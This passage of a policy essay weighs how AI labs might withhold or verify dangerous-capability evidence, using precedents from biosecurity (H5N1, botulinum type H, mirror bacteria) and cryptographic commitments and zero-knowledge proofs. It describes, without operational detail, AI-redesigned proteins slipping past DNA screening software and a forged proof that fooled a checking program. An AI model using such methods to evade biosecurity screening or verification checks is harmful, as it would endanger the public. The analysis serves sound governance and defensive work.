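Arora and colleagues could count attacks on software before and after publication, but biological attacks are too rare for anyone to do the same in biology. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) mentions only one known case of a terrorist group using a biological agent in the United States, when a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made 751 people ill. The evidence on withholding details in biology therefore comes from a handful of disputes.

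The best known of these concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. In debates about pandemics, the term usually means experiments that make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

### The bird flu papers of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and hardly spreads between them. By 2011, about 60% of people with a confirmed infection had died. Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check* reports 466 deaths among 964 confirmed cases since 2003, or 48%. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unconfirmed.

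Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody had known whether the virus could spread this way among mammals. Fouchier sent a paper to Science and Kawaoka sent one to Nature. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both. The board could give advice but could not stop publication.

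The board's members unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full. They recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH, the US agency that had funded both studies, announced the recommendation on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the basic result was worth publishing because countries could prepare for a similar virus to emerge naturally, but that the details might help a person, an organisation or a government to make one. The board therefore accepted the attention hazard of announcing the result in order to warn countries,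 and tried to withhold only the operational information. Its members knew of no earlier recommendation like it in the life sciences.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The government promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them for public health. The journal Science made this a condition of cooperating. According to Holtcamp, it wanted a written, transparent plan for supplying the information to every responsible scientist who asked.

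In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They had to work out who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how to send the information safely, and whether it would stay confidential. No system existed for secretly reaching all the laboratories that monitor flu, which were spread across many countries. Some participants pointed out that the two teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what the journals had removed. The group agreed that redaction wasn't viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results, though it thought other research might one day require a system for sharing details confidentially.

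US export law was another obstacle. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about a later dispute over horsepox, explains that research information kept out of open publication falls under export controls. Scientists would have needed a licence even to discuss it with people abroad, including WHO's partners. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to run a system for sharing the details.

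By November 2012 there was still no such system. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes only two options: scientists could publish the information openly, or the government could severely restrict it, for example by classifying it.

Most of these problems were organisational and arose because the board made its recommendation before anyone had built the system that the recommendation depended on. A lab could avoid some of them by choosing its reviewers and settling the terms of access before it announces that it is withholding a model. The problem of familiar methods would be harder to avoid, because if a lab got dangerous answers from its model with well-known prompting techniques, leaving them out of its report would protect very little.

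### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. Kawaoka had worked with a milder flu virus, while Fouchier had altered the natural H5N1 strain.

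The majority concluded that neither paper would help someone do harm in the near future, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that secrecy would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating.

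The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to combine the two properties, and that the paper would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to make the virus. They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because a virus evolving in nature might acquire quite different mutations, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, argued in testimony published as *Senate Hearing 112-535* that even if officials spotted the mutations in birds at once, they would cull the flock, as they already did with any infected flock. Seasonal flu infects 10% to 20% of the world's population each year. A strain that spread as easily would put millions of lives at risk even if it were 100 times less deadly than H5N1 appeared to be. Anthony Fauci, who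 led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, replied that research often pays off gradually and shouldn't have to show an immediate benefit. That is a good reason to do research but a weaker reason to publish every detail immediately, because a delay of some months wouldn't eliminate a benefit that is years away.

Part of the alarm had rested on a mistake. Fauci told the senators that many people wrongly believed the altered virus had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. One of the researchers gave the board the same clarification at its March meeting. The virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. Inglesby answered that natural H5N1 kills ferrets in the same way, so there was no evidence that the altered virus would be milder in people. The correction didn't settle the argument, but for several months the public had been debating a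 danger without access to the papers that described it.

The board also depended on evidence it couldn't check. Intelligence officials told its members in a classified briefing that publication would add little risk and that secrecy would have serious political consequences. Paul Keim, the acting chair, testified that the supporting information was classified at a higher level than the briefing, so members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". Keim thought the briefing had strongly influenced the votes. The main scientific witnesses were the researchers and a collaborator, all of whom wanted the work published. Reviewers of a withheld model could be in a similar position if the lab gave them summaries and its own staff as witnesses. The NSABB did at least publish its vote and both sides' reasons, and readers learned more from these than they would have from a single agreed verdict.

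Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's later that year. The request for redaction had delayed the first paper by about four and a half months. During that time, flu researchers agreed to a pause on experiments of this kind that eventually lasted a year, and the government adopted a policy for identifying risky projects before they began. Both were useful, but they came from the delay and the publicity, since the plan to give the details only to people who needed them never got started.

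### The toxin that seemed to have no antidote

The dispute over the botulinum toxin "type H" is a better test of what happens when scientists keep a detail secret. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat victims with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralise the poison, and scientists have traditionally sorted the toxins into types by which antitoxin works against them.

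In 2013, researchers reported a toxin from an infant with botulism that none of the standard antitoxins had neutralised. They called it type H, the first new type in four decades, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review. Because they believed there was no antidote, they took the unusual step of withholding the toxin's genetic sequence. If they were right, this was a sensible precaution, since anyone who made the toxin from a published sequence would have had a poison that doctors couldn't treat.

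Other scientists questioned whether the toxin was a new type. A genetic analysis found that it was a hybrid. One part closely resembled a type F toxin, while the part that attaches to nerve cells was about 84% identical to type A. Scientists therefore had good reason to expect antibodies against type A to work, and in 2015 a second study reported that existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin completely.

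Both studies had tested fluid from bacteria that also made a type B toxin, which complicated the results. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, published in 2016, describes tests in which antibodies against type A again completely neutralised the purified hybrid. The hybrid is now usually called FA.

The original researchers' concern was partly justified. The 2018 review notes that antitoxins were 20 to more than 500 times less efficient against the hybrid than against the reference toxins. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, from 2019, reports that the first tests failed even with 595 parts of a research antitoxin to one of toxin, while later tests succeeded with a combination of antitoxins at 20 to 200 parts to one. A hospital might well have needed a larger dose than usual, but that is a much smaller danger than a toxin with no antidote.

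About two years passed between the first report and the study that contradicted it. It is hard to say how much of that delay was due to secrecy. Outsiders needed samples of the toxin as well as its sequence to test an antitoxin, and the laboratory work would have taken time anyway. But publishing the sequence would have let toxin specialists compare it with known toxins, and that comparison would have given them an early reason to doubt the claim.

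The researchers withheld the type H sequence because they thought the toxin had no antidote, and withholding it made that belief harder to test. A second laboratory with the sequence, a sample and a different set of antitoxins could have checked the claim before the announcement, without anyone publishing the sequence. An AI lab could create the same problem if it announced that its model had designed a pathogen that no existing drug could treat, then refused to show anyone the design because no treatment existed.

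### Giving the sensitive data to a third party

In 2025, a team led by Microsoft tried the kind of arrangement that the US government had failed to create in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has ordered the gene for a dangerous protein. The team used freely available AI software to redesign such proteins, changing their sequences in ways that might preserve their function, and tested whether the screening software would still detect them (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

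ChEnected's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that software from four developers failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences for proteins redesigned by AI. After the developers updated it, each version missed only a few percent. The team used another AI program to predict which of the redesigned proteins would fold correctly, but a correct fold doesn't guarantee that a protein is toxic. The results therefore show that the software could miss redesigned sequences, but not how many of the missed sequences would have produced toxic proteins.

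*Science* published the paper with the main results. The team put the more sensitive data and methods, including the redesigned sequences, under tiered access, which lets different people see different amounts of the material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company runs this system with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers apply to IBBIS for the restricted data, so Microsoft doesn't choose who gets to check its work.

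This was easier than sharing the H5N1 details because only a few developers needed the sequences urgently, and the team already knew who they were and could work with them before publication. The developers also had a flaw they could fix. Ordinary readers did not need the sequences to learn how large the gap had been and how far the updates had closed it.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused or how long it takes to decide. The results haven't been very controversial, so few determined sceptics have tested the system. If a lab deposited its evidence for withholding a model, some applicants would want it mainly because they suspected the lab of exaggerating. The organisation holding the evidence would have to accept this as a legitimate reason, at least from people with the right expertise. Otherwise people could get the evidence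 to build on the lab's work but not to check it.

### A 300-page argument against building something

In December 2024, a group of scientists published extensive detail about the dangers of mirror bacteria, which didn't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms to those in nature. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that such bacteria could pose serious risks to people, animals, plants and the environment, and argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

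The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article, covering how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they might do. Several of them had been sceptical at first, and they asked other scientists to look for mistakes. *mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) mentions meetings planned for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to examine the findings.

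The group had good reasons to publish at such length. Its members had nothing to withhold from release, so they could influence events only by persuading the experts who might one day do the work, and those experts would have ignored a warning without supporting detail. The risk of helping someone create mirror life was also small, because it was still a distant prospect. Stanford University's *potential risks of mirror life* (2024) quotes Mark Davis, a co-author, as saying that the possibility was "far in the future" and that thinking about it early could prevent it. The report still created an attention hazard, since anyone looking for a catastrophic weapon could learn from it where to start, but they would have had many years of difficult research ahead.

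A lab that has already trained a dangerous model has less freedom to publish, because someone could use parts of its evidence immediately. The mirror life report is a closer precedent for a lab that decides not to train a particular kind of model at all, such as one specialised in designing viruses. Such a lab could publish its reasoning in detail while the ability was still out of everyone's reach, and it would have no results to withhold.

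### US policy now concentrates on the experiment

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government increasingly tried to deal with dangerous research before anyone had results to publish. The main reason, according to Holtcamp, is that once a manuscript exists, it is virtually impossible to control where it goes.

Epstein describes a 2013 framework that set seven conditions for the US health department to fund experiments making H5N1 more transmissible. Among them, the virus had to be one that could also arise through natural evolution, and the researchers had to expect to share the results widely. An experiment whose results would have to stay secret was therefore ineligible for funding. This requirement avoids the dilemma of 2011 as long as researchers can predict what they will find, but they often can't.

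The government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, introduced a review process in 2017, and wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The government released one on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

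*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow. Creating mirror organisms is one of the seven, so the 2024 warning about them may have helped change the rules within about 19 months. Before an agency can fund an experiment that might turn out to be dangerous, an independent body must review it. That body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

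The policy explicitly includes information hazards among the harms reviewers should consider, but it largely leaves publication decisions to researchers and journals. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for sensitive manuscripts and lists warning publishers before submission as one possible safeguard. In 2012, the NSABB called for a general government system for sharing restricted findings with people who need them, but there is still no such system.

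The policy would also give very little guidance on what to publish to an AI lab that found its model could design a dangerous virus. Purely computational research remains permitted, even when it involves designing new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government lists as a concern. The White House will monitor the use of AI in biology but has not banned it in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). A company that receives no federal research money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

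### What carries over to a withheld model

The NSABB's draft report of November 2012 is a more useful starting point. It lists four features that make openly publishing a flu study especially risky: misuse could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and someone could misuse the study with little further information and only readily available skills and materials. The board added that a study might need special handling even if it lacked some of these features. The table applies the same criteria to three kinds of evidence about a model that is good at biology, and the answers are judgements.

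| NSABB's question | Correct answers about making a pathogen | Elicitation methods | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could misuse cause substantial harm? | Yes | Yes, together with a capable model | Only indirectly, by attracting attention |
| Could the harm come soon? | Yes | Yes, if a capable model is public | Unlikely |
| Are countermeasures missing or inadequate? | Often | Partly, since labs can add safeguards to their own models but not to downloaded ones | Depends on the ability |
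| Would a misuser need little else? | Depends on how complete the answers are | No, they would also need the model and laboratory skills | No, a score contains no instructions |

The case for publishing test scores is much stronger than for the other two kinds of evidence. The H5N1 case supports treating them differently, because the NSABB wanted the world to know the main result even when it unanimously opposed publishing the methods. Most biological research also doesn't need special treatment. Fauci told the Senate that a review of 381 outside grants and contracts at the infectious disease institute had found 10 that raised serious concerns about misuse. Risky answers may well be more common in a test designed to find dangerous abilities, but many of its questions will still concern ordinary laboratory skills.

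The model's answers are the hardest evidence to handle. Correct instructions for making a pathogen are as useful from a model as from a scientist's paper, and a reader can follow them without access to the model. The precedents from biology therefore apply most directly to the test items and transcripts that STREAM allows a lab to redact if an independent body attests to them.

Biology also has nothing quite like a software patch. Updating the screening software helped in the Microsoft case, but only against people who order DNA from companies that screen. Vaccines and treatments usually take years to develop. Fauci told the senators in 2012 that scientists were making progress toward a universal flu vaccine, but declined to predict when it would be ready. The NSABB thought it might be right to delay a publication until countermeasures were tested and widely available.

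A lab that withholds details can still publish them later if they turn out to be harmless, but it can't undo publication. This favours caution with anything that resembles a laboratory method. The type H case shows, though, that secrecy can do harm even when the people who choose it are sincere, because they may be wrong about the danger. The longer a lab expects to keep its evidence secret, the more important it is that someone independent checks it at the start.

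## Whether a claim can be proved without revealing the method

An independent check normally requires someone outside the lab to read the evidence, and that person may leak it or misjudge it. Cryptography can do part of the check without such a reader. A hash commitment prevents the owner of a secret document from changing it later without detection. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret.

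### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document, or to find a second document with the same code.

Suppose a lab wants to record a test result in April but reveal it in August. In April it writes "The model solved 41 of 60 problems", runs the sentence through the function and publishes the resulting code, say 7c1e (a real one would be much longer). In August it publishes the sentence. Anyone can run the sentence through the same function and get 7c1e. If the lab had changed 41 to 51, the codes wouldn't match.

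This example isn't secure yet, because there are only 61 possible scores. In April, a reader could compute the code for all 61 sentences and see which one matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string to the sentence, which it reveals only in August. The lab could also cheat by publishing 61 codes, one for each score, and later opening only the one it liked. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a lab has made and whether it has opened them all.

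In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 such codes, made with a standard function called SHA-3, for work that they couldn't yet describe. The reports and exploits included two attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and three reports on flaws in cryptography software. Once Anthropic publishes the files, readers can confirm that it had exactly those files when it posted the codes.

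A footnote to the post concedes that the files "could be empty". Anyone could detect a completely empty file by computing its code, but they couldn't detect a file full of nonsense that way. Even a genuine file doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help. Anthropic also chose which 15 files to commit to, so these files aren't evidence that the thousands of other findings were similar.

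### How many commitments Anthropic has opened

Anthropic's 135-day limit for publishing the documents ran out on 20 August for any flaw reported by 7 April. In mid-July, still within the limit, the post showed all 15 documents only as codes. One of them looks late, though, because it covers a way to bypass certificate checks that became public on the day of the post, and Anthropic's usual 45-day wait after a patch would have ended in late May. Anthropic may have published those details elsewhere, and it is unclear how many of the 15 documents it has published since July.

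Anthropic now makes commitments on a much larger scale, and its public ledger, launched in May, had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each code commits Anthropic to a structured document that names the project, locates the flaw, describes how to reproduce it, and gives its severity ratings at the time. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document so that readers can recompute the code.

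The closest public figure for how many entries Anthropic has opened is VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed entries, about 3% of the ledger. Anthropic had sent maintainers more than a thousand reports by May, though some were duplicates or withdrawn, and every flaw reported before 20 June had passed the 135-day limit by 2 November. Unless Anthropic has also opened many entries for unfixed flaws, most of the commitments that should be open by now are probably still sealed, and these give a sceptic very little evidence.

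The ledger guards well against selective opening because Anthropic never removes a code, even when it withdraws the finding. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawals and took them as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy. Some of the withdrawn findings were probably mistakes, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the report, because the edited text needs a new code.

The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes each commitment's date from its own records, and notes that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September. Readers can be sure only that a document existed by the day its code first appeared in public. They also can't tell what a lab has left out. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD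 flaw that Anthropic had featured in April, though Anthropic's dashboard has since listed it.

A commitment can't prove that a flaw is severe, but it stops the lab from quietly revising its first assessment. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outside security firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude had rated critical. Anthropic says the maintainers' ratings differ because they apply rules specific to their projects, which the model has no information about. That may be right, but code can't settle a dispute about judgement.

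Before testing a model, a lab could write down the score that would make it withhold the model and publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a code that fixes the score without revealing it. The lab would reveal the score with the results, so readers could check that it hadn't changed the threshold after testing began. This would take almost no effort. The lab could also publish a commitment to its complete transcripts and show them to private reviewers, who would confirm that the files matched the published code. If the lab released the transcripts years later, the public could check that they were the ones the reviewers had read.

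### Proving a statement about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces readers that a claim about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

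Modern zero-knowledge proofs don't need back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can verify the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The same software can handle much longer programs, so in principle it can prove anything about a secret file that a program can check.

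### Google's secret circuits

The most informative test of this idea so far is Google's proof that it had quantum circuits for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. The circuits use Shor's algorithm. Researchers measure the resources a circuit needs mainly by counting its qubits, the units of quantum memory, and its Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long it takes to run.

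Google announced two such circuits on 31 March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The paper estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes.

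Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had found the main improvement about a year earlier and planned to publish it as usual, but he recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that there was pushback. The concern was that if quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. Google decided to publish the computing resources required, with a zero-knowledge proof. Babbush and Neven gave another reason to offer a proof, which is that the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence, so an alarming estimate without support could itself do damage.

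The proof covered one step of the attack, which adds two points on the elliptic curve. The secret input was Google's circuit for that step. The checking program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and gates. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

Readers could then work out how many gates the whole attack needs. The circuit with fewer gates used at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, and looking up values in a table adds about 0.2 million. The attack repeats this step 28 times, so it needs roughly 64 million gates, within the announced limit of 70 million. But the estimate that the attack would take a few minutes also depended on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof didn't cover.

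### A forged proof that passed the check

On 17 April, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Its reported figures were 8.3 million total operations, against Google's 17 million; 1,164 qubits, against 1,175 for Google's smaller circuit; and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof.

Trail of Bits had found bugs in the checking program and had made no advance in quantum computing. One bug let a circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum computer can't. The forged circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. A count of zero would make any expert suspicious, but a cheat could have used the counting bug to claim a believable number.

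Google fixed the program and published a corrected paper, and the scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge systems still require trust. People who would otherwise have relied on quantum computing experts now had to rely on the checking program, the software that compiled it and the people who had reviewed both.

A calculation like the ones for test scores and reviewers, again with made-up numbers, shows how much a bug in the checking program could matter. Suppose a reader gives a lab's claim a 20% chance of being true, a truthful lab would publish a proof that passes the check 90% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the program has a bug that a dishonest lab would find and use. A proof that passes then raises the reader's confidence to about 69%. If public scrutiny of the program cuts the chance of such a bug to 1%, the reader's confidence rises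 to about 96%.

Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and instructions for making proofs. A lab that wants to use such a proof should therefore publish its checking program well before the announcement and pay people to attack it.

### The secret lasted two months

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which gives the full design of circuits very similar to Google's. The table shows the resources needed for one point addition, using the gate counts in Ivezic (2026), *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

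| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney confirmed the match the same day and wasn't surprised. The step of a point addition that uses the most resources is a multiplication, and some months before the announcement Google's researchers had published a way to do it with less memory in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that they had known anyone could uncover the secret by reading their earlier papers and putting "two and two together". An AI lab could easily be in the same position, since its staff publish papers on prompting and agent tools that may contain most of a withheld elicitation method.

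The announcement also attracted people to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could increase the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold. Google's paper led directly to a public contest to design better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which describes the contest, reports a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, better than Google's on both measures. By 12 November the leading entry used 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 gates, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026). That gate count is about a third of Google's lowest, though the comparison is rough because the contest and Google count resources somewhat differently.

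It is hard to say how much of this effort was due to the secrecy. A twentyfold saving in hardware would have interested people anyway, and they might have improved the circuits even sooner if they had been able to see them. But a proof is probably a worse attention hazard than an ordinary announcement, because rivals who read a valid proof know that the result is possible, whereas an unsupported claim may leave them in doubt. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

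Gidney also objected that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. For an AI lab, theft is the more likely danger, because hackers who see proof that the lab holds working exploits will know its servers are worth breaking into.

### Whether two months of secrecy was worth having

Gidney concluded that the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and wrote, "We should just publish openly." Others saw more reason to hold back. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared Google's choice with that of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and didn't publish the answer, although other scientists had published work on nuclear fission freely the year before. The comparison supports withholding the method, but it supports announcing nothing even more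 strongly, because Frisch and Peierls told the British government without making a public announcement and so gave nobody else a reason to repeat the calculation.

Trail of Bits defended embargoes in general. However, it pointed out that a proof can show that a patch is urgent but can't replace eventually publishing the details, which defenders also need.

How useful two months are depends on how quickly defenders can act. Google's secret helped them very little, because nobody could run the circuits and replacing the cryptography will take years. For a software flaw, two months can be most of the time defenders need, since writing a patch takes about two weeks and installing it takes 43 days. So Gidney's verdict seems right for the circuits but doesn't apply to an exploit for a browser that millions of people haven't updated.

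### Which claims about a model could be proved

Google's proof worked because the secret was a fixed file and a program could check whether it met the claim. An exploit is similar, so a lab could write a program that simulates a computer running a particular version of some software, use the exploit as the secret input, and prove that the exploit takes control of the simulated computer. This might take too much computing, since the proving software has to prove every step of the computation. A web browser is far more complicated than Google's simulator, and even for that simulator the researchers seem to have left out some safety checks to save computing, which is how one of the bugs got in.

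Naming the software would also direct attackers to it. The lab could instead prove that it has an exploit for one of ten listed programs without saying which. That would be nearly as persuasive and would give attackers less information.

Proving that the lab has an exploit doesn't show that its model wrote it, since a human expert could have. The lab would also need to prove the model's own computation. It could publish a commitment to the model's parameters and then prove that a model with those parameters produced a given output. Such proofs take far more computing than running the model, so they are poorly suited to an attack that a large model worked on for hours. They also can't rule out that a person supplied the key idea in the prompt, unless the lab reveals the prompt or proves something about it as well.

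The same technique could in theory prove a score on a computer-marked test. But a proof shows only that a successful run exists, so readers would learn nothing about the runs a lab leaves out.

The table gives a judgement of how far such a proof could support various claims.

| Claim | What a program could check | What readers would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has an exploit for a certain program | Whether the exploit works in a simulation | That the model wrote it, and with how much help |
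| The model reached a certain score on a computer-marked test | Whether a model with sealed parameters gave those answers | That the lab hid no worse runs and hadn't trained the model on the questions |
| The model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen | Only whether they match a sealed answer key | The experts who wrote the key |
| The model can break into a defended company | Only whether it beats a simulated defence | That real defenders would do no better |
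| The model gives novices dangerous abilities | Only whether the lab did its sums correctly | That the people were novices and the results are real |

The claims that matter most for biology are near the bottom of the table. No program can check whether a laboratory protocol works, and uplift depends on what people managed to do and how experts judged it. A lab could seal the data from an uplift study and prove that novices with the model scored an average of 30 percentage points higher than those without it. But it could have invented all the data, so someone independent would have to watch the study.

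For claims about breaking into software, there is a simpler alternative to a zero-knowledge proof. The software's maintainer could put a random number on a fully updated machine and ask the lab to have its model break in and read it. If the model succeeded, the maintainer could tell the public. The maintainer might learn how the exploit works by recording the attack, but needs to know that anyway.
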